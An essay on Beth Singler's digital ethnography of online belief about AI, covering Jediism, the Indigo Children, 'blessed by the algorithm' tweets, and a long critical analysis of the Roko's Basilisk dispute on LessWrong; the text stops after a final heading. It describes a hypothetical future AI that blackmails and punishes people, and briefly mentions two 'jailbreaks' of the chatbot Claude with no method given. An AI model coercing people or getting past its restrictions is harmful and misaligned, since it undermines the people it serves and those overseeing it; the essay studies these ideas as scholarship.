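# Beth Singler's digital ethnography of online AI communities and discourse

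## Beth Singler and her way of studying belief online

Beth Singler is a British anthropologist of religion who studies what people say and believe about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her evidence comes from the internet, including forum threads, tweets, pictures from image searches, and replies on question-and-answer sites. She reads this material roughly as an anthropologist in a village would listen to conversation, to learn how people make sense of something they only partly understand. She leaves it to others to judge whether they are right about AI. Her subjects include gig workers who joke that an algorithm has blessed them, churches that try out chatbots, and users of LessWrong, a forum where a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk set off a dispute that she compares with older religious arguments. This kind of work is called digital ethnography, the study of a group or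 a way of talking by observing, and sometimes joining, its life online.

Singler came to AI from the study of religion. According to her curriculum vitae (Singler, 2026), she wrote her three Cambridge theses on modern pagan witchcraft, the pro-anorexia movement and a New Age community called the Indigo Children. She therefore developed her way of working on groups that outsiders found easy to laugh at, before she turned to AI. In February 2016 she joined the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, where her work included fieldwork among AI technologists. She held a research fellowship in AI at Homerton College, Cambridge, from 2018 to 2022, and then became Assistant Professor in Digital Religion(s) at the University of Zurich.

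### Jedi and Indigo Children

Both of her main early cases are new religious movements (religious groups of recent origin) or close to it. Jediism takes the *Star Wars* films as its chief source. In the 2001 census, 390,127 people in Britain gave their religion as Jedi after an online campaign to mock the question, and 176,632 did so in 2011. Most were joking, but researchers could not tell the believers from the pranksters using census returns alone. According to a 2014 University of Cambridge feature, Singler put the vocal Jedi community at roughly 2,000 people, or about one for every 88 who answered "Jedi" in 2011.

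The religion scholar James Lewis had argued that new religions gain legitimacy through charisma, rationality or tradition, and a religion based on films would seem to have no tradition to appeal to. In *SEE MOM IT IS REAL* (2014), Singler followed the e-mail campaigns and the later talk on Twitter and forums, and concluded that this talk, including the jokes, had itself become a tradition. Believers could cite the census, tax law and even unfriendly remarks in a parliamentary debate as proof that their religion existed. Each mention gave them more to cite, which added to the religion's legitimacy. Singler applies this idea in her work on AI, where she treats parody and metaphor as possible sources of belief.

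Singler's study of the Indigo Children took far longer, with fieldwork from October 2011 to October 2014. In the late 1970s the American psychic Nancy Ann Tappe said that she saw children being born with an indigo aura, a sign of a more evolved generation, and adults later took up the label for themselves or their offspring. As Singler describes in *My Brother, the Insect* (2015), she read and posted on forums and Facebook groups, interviewed people face to face and over Skype, circulated an online survey and went to events. She also took part in meditations and psychic readings and tried to see auras. Several informants diagnosed her as an Indigo Child, an identity she did not adopt. She could not observe lurkers, who read an online community without posting, because a researcher can see only the people who write.

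Singler's offline work corrected what she saw online. In *Sex (Got Your Attention) with 'Mystery Relatives'*, a post on her research blog, she recounts a visit to a New Age fair in King's Lynn, a town in eastern England. She handed out forms asking people to write down whatever came to mind for four terms, and got 23 back. "Indigo Children" drew the fewest responses, and many people admitted they had never heard of it. She concluded that the idea looked more widespread online than off, and that someone who talked only to Indigos might think a great many people held it. The sample is tiny, as she says herself, but it is a direct check on the most likely error in online fieldwork, which is overestimating how common a belief is. Her later studies of AI rarely include such a simple check.

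### From a phrase to a finding

Singler gives her fullest account of digital fieldwork on pages 19 to 38 of *The Indigo Children* (2017), the book based on her doctorate. Her steps are easier to follow in a single study, her article *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), about people who use that phrase when a platform's software seems to have favoured them.

Singler's method begins with long observation that has no particular target. She was already watching how people on Twitter talked about AI when she noticed the phrase "blessed by the algorithm"; she did not find it by drawing a random sample of tweets. This is normal in ethnography and helps researchers find things they would not have thought to ask about, but a scholar of religion is especially likely to notice religious language. This kind of observation can show that a way of talking exists, but not how common it is.

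Online talk has no natural boundary, so Singler next sets one using the sociologist Christine Hine's notion of an "internet event", a limited moment that a researcher can treat as a field site. Here the event was the set of tweets containing the phrase. Her approach rests on a premise from the anthropologists Heather Horst and Daniel Miller, whose six principles of digital anthropology she reduces to the claim that digital life is real and has value, both for the people who live it and for research. On that view, a tweet is something a person did, as much as a remark in a pub is, and is worth studying even without an offline counterpart, though the people who tweet do not necessarily speak for anyone else.

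Singler then ran a search that produced a corpus, the set of items a study analyses, of 181 tweets dated from September 2014 to October 2019. She coded them by hand, which means she read each tweet and assigned it to a category herself instead of using software. She drew the categories from her reading of the tweets. A human coder can catch irony that a keyword count would miss, but can also see irony or piety that the writer did not intend. Singler warned of this risk in the 2014 feature, where she said it is easy online to assume that other people use words as you do.

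After sorting the tweets, Singler asks what they imply about how a person gains the algorithm's favour (by luck, money, prayer or virtue) and compares the answers with the ways believers have tried to influence a god. She then looks for links to life offline, and in this case has only one, a tweet in which a Twitter executive repeated what a Lyft driver had said aloud. For earlier research she had interviewed members of some of the groups in the article, but she reports no interviews with the people who wrote the tweets.

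Singler relies more on offline observation in some of her other work. For *Stalking Religion*, another post on her blog, she took notes at a technology trade fair where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI to more than 400 people. His talk struck her as "near prophetic", while the company seminars around it dealt with cyber-security and virtual assistants. She would not have seen that contrast at a single venue if she had only collected posts about Bostrom.

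### Three ideas she reads with

Edward Bailey, an English priest and scholar, used the term "implicit religion" for commitments that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. He offered three working definitions: commitment; an "integrating focus", around which a person or group organises the rest of life; and an intensive concern with extensive effects, felt so strongly that it affects everything else. None of these requires a god. Critics usually object that the definitions are too broad, since a devoted football supporter might meet all three.

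Bailey's definitions pose a further difficulty for Singler because they concern the place a commitment has in somebody's life. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, put her readings of online thought experiments in his tradition, but the evidence they mention is that the posts repeat the structure and imagery of earlier religious debates. A text can resemble a sermon without anyone organising their life around it, so to meet Bailey's standard a study has to show what people do because of the belief.

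Methodological agnosticism is the rule that scholars of religion do not judge whether the beliefs they study are true. Singler and Eiviler cite the sociologist Eileen Barker for it. An exchange at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain, in 2024 shows how Singler practises it. An audience member asked whether AI would lead to "fake religions", and she replied by questioning the word "fake".

The rule against judging a belief is harder to follow with AI than with auras. The two scholars also recommend being suspicious of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that inflates the technology it attacks, and they apply the word to the 2023 "pause letter" on AI. That looks like a judgment of the belief, since a warning is hype only if it overstates the danger. They confuse two documents as well, and declining to judge a belief does not excuse getting its history wrong. The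 sentence they quote about the "risk of extinction from AI" comes from a Center for AI Safety statement of May 2023, which did not ask for a pause. The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier.

Singler takes the word "entanglement" from Courtney Bender's ethnography of spiritual seekers in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She uses it to mean that religion and AI shape each other and that nobody can neatly separate them. Pastors write sermons with ChatGPT, and engineers who reject religion invoke gods and demons to explain what they are building. She wants to challenge the assumption that religion belongs to the past and AI to the future, and her examples do this effectively. Entanglement is weaker as a hypothesis, because it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

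### The people she writes about

LessWrong is a discussion forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Its users post long essays and argue in the comments. The community around it, the rationalists, aims to improve human reasoning, for instance by attaching probabilities to beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. It also discusses AI risk at length. Some of its members hold very strong views. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Singler later interviewed him for a BBC radio documentary on *The Terminator*, and he told her that such "soft" science fiction did not interest him.

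Transhumanists hold that technology can and should remove basic human limits such as ageing and death. Many are firm atheists. A few have embraced religion, including Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church, a new religious movement that hopes to build gods and resurrect the dead by engineering. Prisco says that most transhumanists would rather keep God out of transhumanism.

Singularitarians expect AI to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, an event they call the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. A person can belong to all three camps, but many people don't. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Singler's term "AI apocalypticism", the expectation that AI will end the present order of the world, covers both views.

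### The studies

Singler's main studies of online talk vary a good deal in scale.

| Published | Subject | Where the material came from | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Jediism | E-mail campaigns, Twitter, forums | Two censuses, 2001 and 2011 |
| 2017 | Indigo Children | Forums, social media, interviews, events, a survey | Three years; at one point almost 60 possible interviewees and 33 online sources |
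| 2018 | Roko's Basilisk | LessWrong, Reddit, blogs | One dispute |
| 2019 | AI apocalypticism | A transhumanist conference and LessWrong | One event and one forum |
| 2020 | "Blessed by the algorithm" | Twitter | 181 tweets |
| 2020 | The "AI creation" meme | Images online | Reworkings of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* |
| 2023 | "Will AI create a religion?" | Social media, question-and-answer sites, blogs, fiction, published interviews | Twelve kinds of answer |
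| 2024 | Unusual conversations with the chatbot Claude, with the roboticist Murray Shanahan | Online discussions and the authors' own chats | Two "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a chatbot past its restrictions |

After her work on the Indigo Children, Singler studies mostly text and pictures posted online, and relies less on long acquaintance with particular people. Singler and Eiviler write that scholars who dismissed such posts as fleeting and "statistically negligible" missed the detail in them, including how little time now passes between having a feeling and publishing it. This is a good defence of close reading, but it doesn't support claims about what a whole community thinks.

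Her book *Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction* (2024) gathers much of this work into a textbook with twenty case studies. The first half covers established religions, which she groups by whether they reject AI, adopt it or adapt to a world with it. The second half covers implicit religion among transhumanists and others, with cases as small as one person's romance with a chatbot.

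Since January 2025 Singler has led a Zurich project on "post-AI religion", which studies how religion and AI disrupt each other now that AI is a familiar part of life. Eiviler, the project's postdoctoral researcher, has experience of fieldwork with robots, and the doctoral student Accursio Graffeo is writing on new religious movements centred on AI. In August 2025 Singler presented a study with Gerold Schneider of Zurich and Katja Valaskivi of Helsinki on how Reddit users discuss the singularity.

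## Roko's Basilisk: reading a LessWrong dispute as implicit religion

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent future AI might punish people who knew it was possible but did too little to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for more than five years. Singler wrote about the episode in the first paper from her AI project at the Faraday Institute. Whether her reading is right depends partly on what Roko argued, which many retellings get wrong.

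### The post and the ban

Roko started from a worry about charity. On 22 July he wrote about donors to the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation behind LessWrong (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and the strain that heavy giving put on their relationships. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". One can piece its argument together from RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki whose editors are hostile to LessWrong, and Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a copy of the LessWrong wiki's own page. It runs roughly like this:

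1. People will build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for human goals as they would look after further moral progress.
2. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would want to have existed sooner.
3. The AI can work out how people in its past reasoned, and can run simulations of them. Yudkowsky held that an exact copy of you is you, so you should fear what happens to the copy.
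4. A threat can influence people who lived before the AI that makes it, provided they can foresee it.
5. The AI may therefore commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.

The fourth step is the strange one. On the standard account, causal decision theory, an agent should weigh only what its choice will cause. An AI that followed this theory would never punish people for not giving money, because punishment couldn't change whether they had given it. In Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, an agent also considers how its choice is correlated with other agents' predictions of it. Two copies of one program, each deciding whether to cooperate with the other, can then both cooperate, because each can predict that the other will make the same choice. Roko extended this from cooperation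 to blackmail. If Alice can predict that Bob, who does not exist yet, will hurt her unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to pay, and her paying gives Bob a reason to be an agent who would carry out the threat. The threat works only on people who have thought about it, so reading the argument would put you in danger.

Roko concluded that donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket and promising to give away any winnings, because on the "many worlds" view of quantum mechanics some version of them would win. More importantly, he thought researchers should not build this kind of AI at all. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

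Yudkowsky answered in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, since only thinking about them that way could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He also doubted that anyone knew enough for the threat to work. Within four hours of Roko's post, he had removed it and the whole discussion, with a notice that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

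The ban made the post famous. Roko left the site, and moderators kept deleting comments about the topic, many of which argued against the idea. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong's members "really do believe" in the dangerous idea. Because members could not discuss it on their own forum, RationalWiki remained the main source for years. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011. It alludes to the legendary creature that kills with a glance, through a 1988 David Langford story about an image that destroys the minds of those who see it. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the Basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky gave his side on Reddit that year, and LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

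### Singler's reading

Singler presented her interpretation at the 2016 Denton Conference on Implicit Religion, and announced it on her blog under the title "Don't Read This Post". She published the full article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), in the journal *Implicit Religion*. In the abstract, she argues that the thought experiment owes a debt to older religious arguments, above all Pascal's wager, and that people's expectations of "the Singularity as a being with agency" are a case of implicit religion. She also argues there that a community that derides religion and contrasts it with human rationality has nonetheless gone back to religious stories and images.

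In the conference abstract, she makes the third claim by describing forums like LessWrong as engaged in "moral boundary making between the religious and the secular", and says she will not debate the logic or validity of the thought experiment. She was blunter with the press, saying in *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk*, an article on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, "This narrative is an example of implicit religion."

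Singler uses "Singularity" as a name for the AI itself, whereas Roko's post uses it for an event and calls the resulting AI a "singleton". A phrase like "the Singularity will punish you" sounds much more like theology than anything Roko wrote. Roko did treat the AI as an agent with goals that rewards and punishes, so the difference in wording doesn't refute her second claim. But decision theorists treat every party to a problem as an agent, including programs playing simple games, and that habit has no obvious religious source.

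### How far the likeness to Pascal goes

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that you should bet on God even if you can't tell whether God exists. If God exists with probability *p* and the reward for believing is infinite, the expected gain from believing is *p* × ∞ − *c*, where *c* is what you give up to live devoutly. That gain is infinite for any *p* above zero.

For the Basilisk, let *q* be the probability that the AI comes to exist and punishes you for not giving, *L* the badness of the punishment, and *c* the cost of giving. Fear is a reason to give only if *qL* > *c*. The punishment in Roko's post is enormous but apparently finite, so the size of *q* matters. Roko later wrote of probabilities of about 1 in 500, at which giving makes sense if the punishment would be more than 500 times as bad as losing the money. RationalWiki's editors suggest that probabilities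 below 1 in 10³⁰ are too small to care about. At 1 in 10³⁰, the punishment would have to be more than 10³⁰ times as bad.

| | Pascal's wager | Roko's Basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| The stake | A devout life | All disposable income |
| The outcome at risk | Infinite reward and, in many versions, infinite punishment | Vast punishment, with no special reward for giving |
| Who is in danger | Everyone | People who know about the risks and give too little |
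| The powerful being | Exists or not, whatever people do | Does not exist yet and needs human help |
| The author's conclusion | Live as a believer | Do not build this kind of AI |

The two arguments share a well-known weakness. Pascal considered only one god, and another god might punish people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, another AI might punish people who gave. If the probability of that is *r*, and the punishment is equally bad, giving is worthwhile only when (*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*, and nobody has a good reason to think *q* is larger than *r*. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI is just as easy to imagine. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to the wager and accepted that this objection defeats both.

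The likeness to Pascal's wager also breaks down at a more basic point. Pascal's God exists or doesn't, and no decision of yours can change *p*. Roko's AI would punish people only because the prospect of punishment makes them give. If you would never give in, it gains nothing by threatening you, so *q* falls towards zero and you lose nothing by refusing. Yudkowsky made this point in his angry first comment and recommended ignoring all such blackmail, though he admitted that he could not yet prove it formally. A believer also wants to spread Pascal's wager, since hearing it can only help, whereas on Roko's argument the people who never hear about the problem enjoy "a world of fun and plenty".

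This is a problem for Singler's decision not to examine the argument's logic. She can decline to say whether the argument is sound, but she can't say how much it owes to Pascal without looking at how it works. "Debt" is also a stronger word than "likeness", because it implies that Roko or his readers borrowed from the religious argument. The ideas Roko cited were timeless decision theory and CEV. Familiarity with the idea of hell may have made the result more frightening, but that is hard to show.

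Rationalists had also noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager. They use the name "Pascal's mugging" for arguments in which a tiny chance of a gigantic outcome is supposed to override everything else. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, writes that philosophers in these circles generally regard such arguments as unwanted paradoxes and look for ways to defeat them. Brennan adds that people who worry about advanced AI mostly expect it soon and are not acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. So even a close resemblance between the Basilisk and Pascal's wager would have little bearing on the ordinary case for worrying about AI.

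### What her sources can show

The 23 entries in the reference list of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* show how hard it is to study a deleted conversation. Singler cites Roko's post from a copy on RationalWiki and Yudkowsky's reply from a screenshot on the same site. These are valuable records of something LessWrong had removed, but she also cites RationalWiki's general article on LessWrong, and RationalWiki's editors had a view of the affair. Her conference abstract describes the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable", a phrase that also appears in a later copy of RationalWiki's article on the Basilisk. It is unclear who borrowed from whom. Roko wanted people not to build the AI, so "inevitable" is an odd description of it.

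Two of the other entries are threads from r/rokosbasilisk, a Reddit forum devoted to the subject. They date from August and October 2015, five years after the event, and judging by their titles, both try to refute the argument. They are good evidence of how the story continued to circulate among people who enjoyed or feared it, but their writers may have had no connection to LessWrong. Six entries are by Yudkowsky, including comments from 2010 and 2014. Apart from him and Roko, hardly anyone from LessWrong appears in the list under their own name, so the paper has few identifiable sources for "the reactions from among the community", which its abstract says it will consider.

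Singler also cites the LessWrong wiki's page as it stood in 2016. The revision history of Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* lists many later edits, including one in September 2020 that restored a large block of missing quotations, so anyone who checks her citation today will read a different text. Online fieldwork often has this problem, which researchers can solve by keeping dated copies.

There is some evidence that the idea distressed people, but not much. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares over it, and later said he wished he had never come across the ideas that led to his post. Yudkowsky spoke of several harmed readers without naming any. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote a separate article, with a section of reassurance, because frightened LessWrong readers had started e-mailing them. They don't say how many readers wrote.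 Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the Basilisk very seriously.

The only numbers on anxiety about the Basilisk come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, which asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about it. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents were self-selected, and "any sort of anxiety" could include both brief unease and serious distress. Even so, the figures count against both the picture of a terrified community and the claim that nobody minded. Singler's reference list does not include the survey.

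Yudkowsky's own explanation weakens the idea that he banned the post because he believed it. He wrote on Reddit in 2014 that it had been obvious to him that an AI built on CEV would not torture anyone for having heard of Roko's idea. He was shocked that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might really hurt readers. He feared that somebody might fix the argument so that it worked, and he saw no reason to keep the post up, since reading it could do nobody any good. He also admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" and had failed to make clear that he didn't think Roko was right.

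This account is self-interested and came four years later, and Yudkowsky's 2010 comment is more alarmed than it suggests. He wrote then that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", but in the same comment he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. Most likely, he thought the danger improbable but not impossible, and panicked. An observer who saw only the deleted comments could easily mistake his reaction for the enforcement of a taboo.

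### Whether "religion" is the right word

A likeness to Pascal is not enough by Bailey's standard, but there are a few signs of people acting on the Basilisk. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really carrying out his lottery scheme, he answered "sure", and according to RationalWiki some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the traces from which an AI could reconstruct them. Critics often say that the argument was used to raise money, but the LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that they never cite anyone who used it that way. On this evidence, a handful of people took the Basilisk seriously. Many more have organised their careers or giving around the dangers of AI, but someone can do that and still think the Basilisk is silly.

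Perhaps rationalism as a whole is the better candidate. The usual complaint is that almost anything qualifies as a religion. In *Is Everything A Religion* (2015), Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent among the rationalists, applies the label to not stepping in front of buses, which has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways, and crossing guards as priests. He then concedes that this goes too far, because some causes do seem more religious than others. People can build a life philosophy, a taste in art and a whole circle of friends around environmentalism, but hardly around gun control. He would call movements like environmentalism communities or cultures, since "religion" suggests blind faith. Rationalism has its own fiction, meetings and canon of essays, and looks much more like environmentalism than gun control, so his objection is to the connotations of the word.

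Rationalists still argue among themselves about whether their movement is a religion. *Is rationalism a religion*, a recent LessWrong post, lists the movement's revered texts, private vocabulary, schisms and story about the end of the world, and concludes that rationalism is at least "religion-ish". The post accepts that rationalist beliefs are not supernatural and that members are supposed to give them up if the evidence turns against them. But it argues that people who think about building a nearly all-powerful being and living forever must feel much as a devout Christian does when thinking about heaven.

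The replies were mostly unfriendly. One commenter asked what anybody would do differently if the answer were yes. Another, who is both religious and a rationalist, observed that nobody needs to write a post proving that Islam is a religion. A third offered the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, as a counterexample. It began with the idea that Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) might be central, and dropped that idea after finding that teaching the formula did not help much. The author answered the denials by saying that cults deny being religions far more often than other groups do, giving a ratio of ten to one that seems to be a guess. But if denial counts as evidence for the label, members cannot show that it is wrong.

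Singler's discussion of boundary making avoids this problem. She doesn't need rationalism to be a religion in order to study how its members separate themselves from religion, why the comparison bothers them, and how they react when one of them proposes an idea that resembles hell. Their objections are therefore part of her material and don't refute her. This is the best-supported part of her interpretation, and it would hold even if Pascal had no influence on the Basilisk.

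Other writers use the label as a criticism. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres accused rationalists of creating "a disturbing secular religion". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism (which uses evidence to try to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres says this bundle is broad enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies" and has shaped all the major AI companies. Brennan objects that the beliefs do not come as a package, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also argues that atheists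 have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar and historian of religion at Yale, takes the religious reading furthest. His *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025) opens with the Basilisk, which he misdates to 2014, and applies a test from a 1979 American court case, *Malnak v. Yogi*. The test asks whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. May finds that effective altruism and rationalism pass, though he admits that the last part is the hardest. He cites the pledge to give away ten per cent of one's income, which resembles a tithe. He concludes that policymakers should treat advice on AI from effective altruists and rationalists as they would advice from a religious group.

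That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance. A Catholic doctor may oppose a treatment because of Church teaching or because the trial data are bad, and outsiders can assess the second reason without sharing the doctor's faith. Most arguments about AI risk are of the second kind, because anyone can inspect the experiments and dispute the forecasts. May has a fair point about disclosure, since it is useful to know when a field's experts all belong to one social circle, but that applies to any social circle, religious or not. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, also moves from describing apocalyptic talk about AI to judging AI itself, when she says that such talk lends agency to what is "functionally still just a tool". Singler avoids this step because she declines to rule on the Basilisk's validity.

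She has also distanced herself from Torres's phrase "secular religion". In February 2023 she published a blog post on why the distinction between "secular religion" and "religion" matters. Singler (2023) writes in *New blog post on secular religion* that recent descriptions of longtermism and effective altruism as secular religions prompted the post, and she later described it as contesting the concept. Her objection is to the terms of the debate and is not a defence of either movement.

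It is harder to say what Singler herself means by "religion". In a 2023 exchange about her study of the tweets, the media scholar Giulia Evolvi, in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, praised her for not getting stuck in definitions but asked what makes such material religious, and how one can identify and analyse it as religion. Singler (2023), in *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods*, replied that any written definition will be partial and proposed a "theory of religious mind" instead. In this approach, the researcher assumes that people already have some idea of what religion is and act accordingly, so when they use religious images they may be doing something religious by their own understanding of the word. She conceded that another part of her answer, that religion is whatever scholars of religion study, is a tautology.

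The proposal suits someone who jokes about the algorithm's blessing and half means it, but it fits the Basilisk badly. By Singler's own account, the people on LessWrong thought of religion as an error they had left behind. If their idea of religion is the one that counts, most of them were not doing anything religious when they argued about Roko's post. Roko did write that the future might be "a living hell" for some donors, but Singler lists "hell on earth" among the everyday expressions people use without thinking about theology. The advice to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer" came from RationalWiki's editors. To call the dispute religious against the participants' own understanding, Singler would need a definition that does not depend on what they think, such as Bailey's.

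## A transhumanist conference and the LessWrong forum: what an observer can learn

Singler has also proposed a religious interpretation to transhumanists in person, and they rejected it. She describes the exchange in a 2019 article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. The article compares a small transhumanist conference in Britain, which she attended, with the LessWrong forum, which she mostly read without posting. She treats the conference as a case of "existential hope", the belief that technology will give people a far better kind of life, and the forum as a case of "existential despair", the fear that technology will leave people dominated or dead.

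Singler's article began as a keynote talk at a conference on AI and the apocalypse, held in Bedford in April 2018. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain the unlikely venue in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. A group called the Panacea Society had waited in Bedford for the return of Jesus, on land its members believed was the Garden of Eden. After the last member died in 2012, the society became a charitable trust, which set up a centre to study such movements. Robert Geraci gave the other keynote. He had argued for years that popular writers on AI such as Kurzweil borrow the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people trapped in failing bodies expect a glorious new world and new bodies to enjoy it in. Singler builds on that comparison, so she already had a religious pattern in mind when she read her field notes.

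### Two days at a conference

A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the transhumanist conference. Its Facebook group had several hundred members, but Singler saw only 50 to 60 people on the busier second day. On the first day she counted about four men for every woman. Most of the audience were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering.

The society wanted to find one rule to guide every other ethical decision, and its members thought only rational enquiry could find it. A speaker whom Singler calls E argued that people have a duty to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. He saw discontent and greed as leftovers of natural selection, and hoped technology could make people happier from birth. Audience members raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that Huxley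 had described a stagnant society. He said low mood goes with defeat and subordination, so happier citizens would be more active and would change who holds power.

The discussion moved on to "posthumans" who would leave an Earth that people in the room described as disposable. Singler compares these posthumans to the "purified and glorified new bodies" of the resurrected in Geraci's summary of early Christian hope. She noticed that E told the young academics in front of him to do more than write journal articles. She thinks such calls to action show that apocalyptic belief is more than talk.

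This half of the article is good fieldwork. Singler heard the objections as well as the speeches, and could watch a speaker respond to them. She didn't follow anyone afterwards to see whether they acted on what they had heard, so she can't say what place these hopes had in their lives, which she would need to know to apply Bailey's idea of implicit religion.

### The evidence from the forum

Singler's evidence of despair on LessWrong is much thinner. The only forum post she quotes at length is Yudkowsky's 2010 notice banning discussion of Roko's Basilisk. In it, Yudkowsky reports that other people were harmed, but Singler quotes none of them.

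The other expressions of despair she quotes come from Twitter. Some people were reacting to a 2018 video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, often with jokes about the *Terminator* films. Another had watched AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the game of Go. One person said they would choose not to have children if an AI were going to torment every child as the Basilisk would. Singler presents this as a case of the Basilisk affecting someone's life decisions, but it is a hypothetical remark in an argument about ethics. She includes the tweets because ideas from LessWrong spread beyond the forum. They do, but she gives no sign that the people who wrote these tweets had ever used it.

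Singler uses the 2016 survey to describe LessWrong's members. Their average age was 28, and 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views. She gives the number of white non-Hispanic respondents as 2,059 out of 3,181, which would be 65%, but the survey's organisers put the share at 85.8% of those who answered, and only 3,083 people took part. A larger problem is that the survey covers a much wider circle than the forum. The organisers were trying to reach LessWrong's "diaspora", including people who had moved on to other blogs. Only 13.4% of those who answered were regular readers of LessWrong itself, compared with 63.7% for Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex.

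The same survey had a long section on the Basilisk, which Singler doesn't use. The organisers asked people for the longest time they had ever spent worrying about it. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 had never worried and 711 had worried for an hour at most. Twenty-five had worried for a week or longer. Very few of them despaired, if despair means worrying for more than an hour. When asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1%) said yes, 1,055 (71.8%) said no, and the rest accepted the argument but not its conclusions.

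Singler repeats the accusation that the Basilisk was a way to raise money for AI research, and suggests that critics might compare such donations to medieval indulgences. In the survey, people who accepted Roko's argument were about twice as likely as others to have given to MIRI, the research institute linked to LessWrong. But together they had given $6,601, about 5% of the total, which is roughly their share of the respondents. People who already worry about AI are more likely both to take the Basilisk seriously and to give to MIRI, so the higher rate of giving doesn't show that fear of the Basilisk brought in money.

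### Anxiety and "mind out of place"

Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". The researcher records incidents of fear, describes the forms they take, and explains them using wider knowledge about culture. One of her examples comes from the Druze, a Middle Eastern religious community that believes in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may say that he drowned in an earlier life, and an observer would need to know about the belief to make sense of his explanation.

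Explaining a fear by its cultural influences works well when the fear depends on a belief that nobody can check. It helps less with AI, because people can examine AI systems, and some of them may be afraid because of what they found. An observer who looks only for cultural influences will tend to explain both sorts of fear in the same way.

Singler also finds anxiety beneath hope, since people who long for a world without suffering are unhappy with this one. Geraci and Robinson take this to be her main argument. The claim is probably true, but almost any effort to improve something, such as a campaign for clean drinking water, starts with dissatisfaction. The claim would be more informative if she had shown that these transhumanists were more anxious than other students, or that their anxiety explained which future they hoped for.

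Singler's most original suggestion in the article is that people become anxious about AI when they perceive a mind somewhere they don't expect one. She calls this "mind out of place", after the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained taboos about dirt in *Purity and Danger* (1966) as reactions to "matter out of place". Shoes are not dirty in themselves, for example, but they are on the dining table. The Basilisk is an extreme case of mind out of place, because it seems to influence people now although it doesn't exist yet. Singler connects the idea with liminality, the anthropologists' term for the middle stage of a ritual, when a person has left one status but not yet reached the next.

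The idea fits the reactions to the leaping robot. It also fits one speaker's reaction at the conference, which took place during AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He was delighted with the result because he had won a bet about when a machine would achieve it. He expected to find something like a mind in the machine, and that didn't trouble him.

LessWrong is a harder case for the theory. Its users expected machine minds long before most people did, so they ought to have been among the least anxious. But Yudkowsky is afraid of what a superintelligent AI would do, and he would have the same reason to fear it even if everyone had grown used to machines that think.

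### A reading the participants rejected

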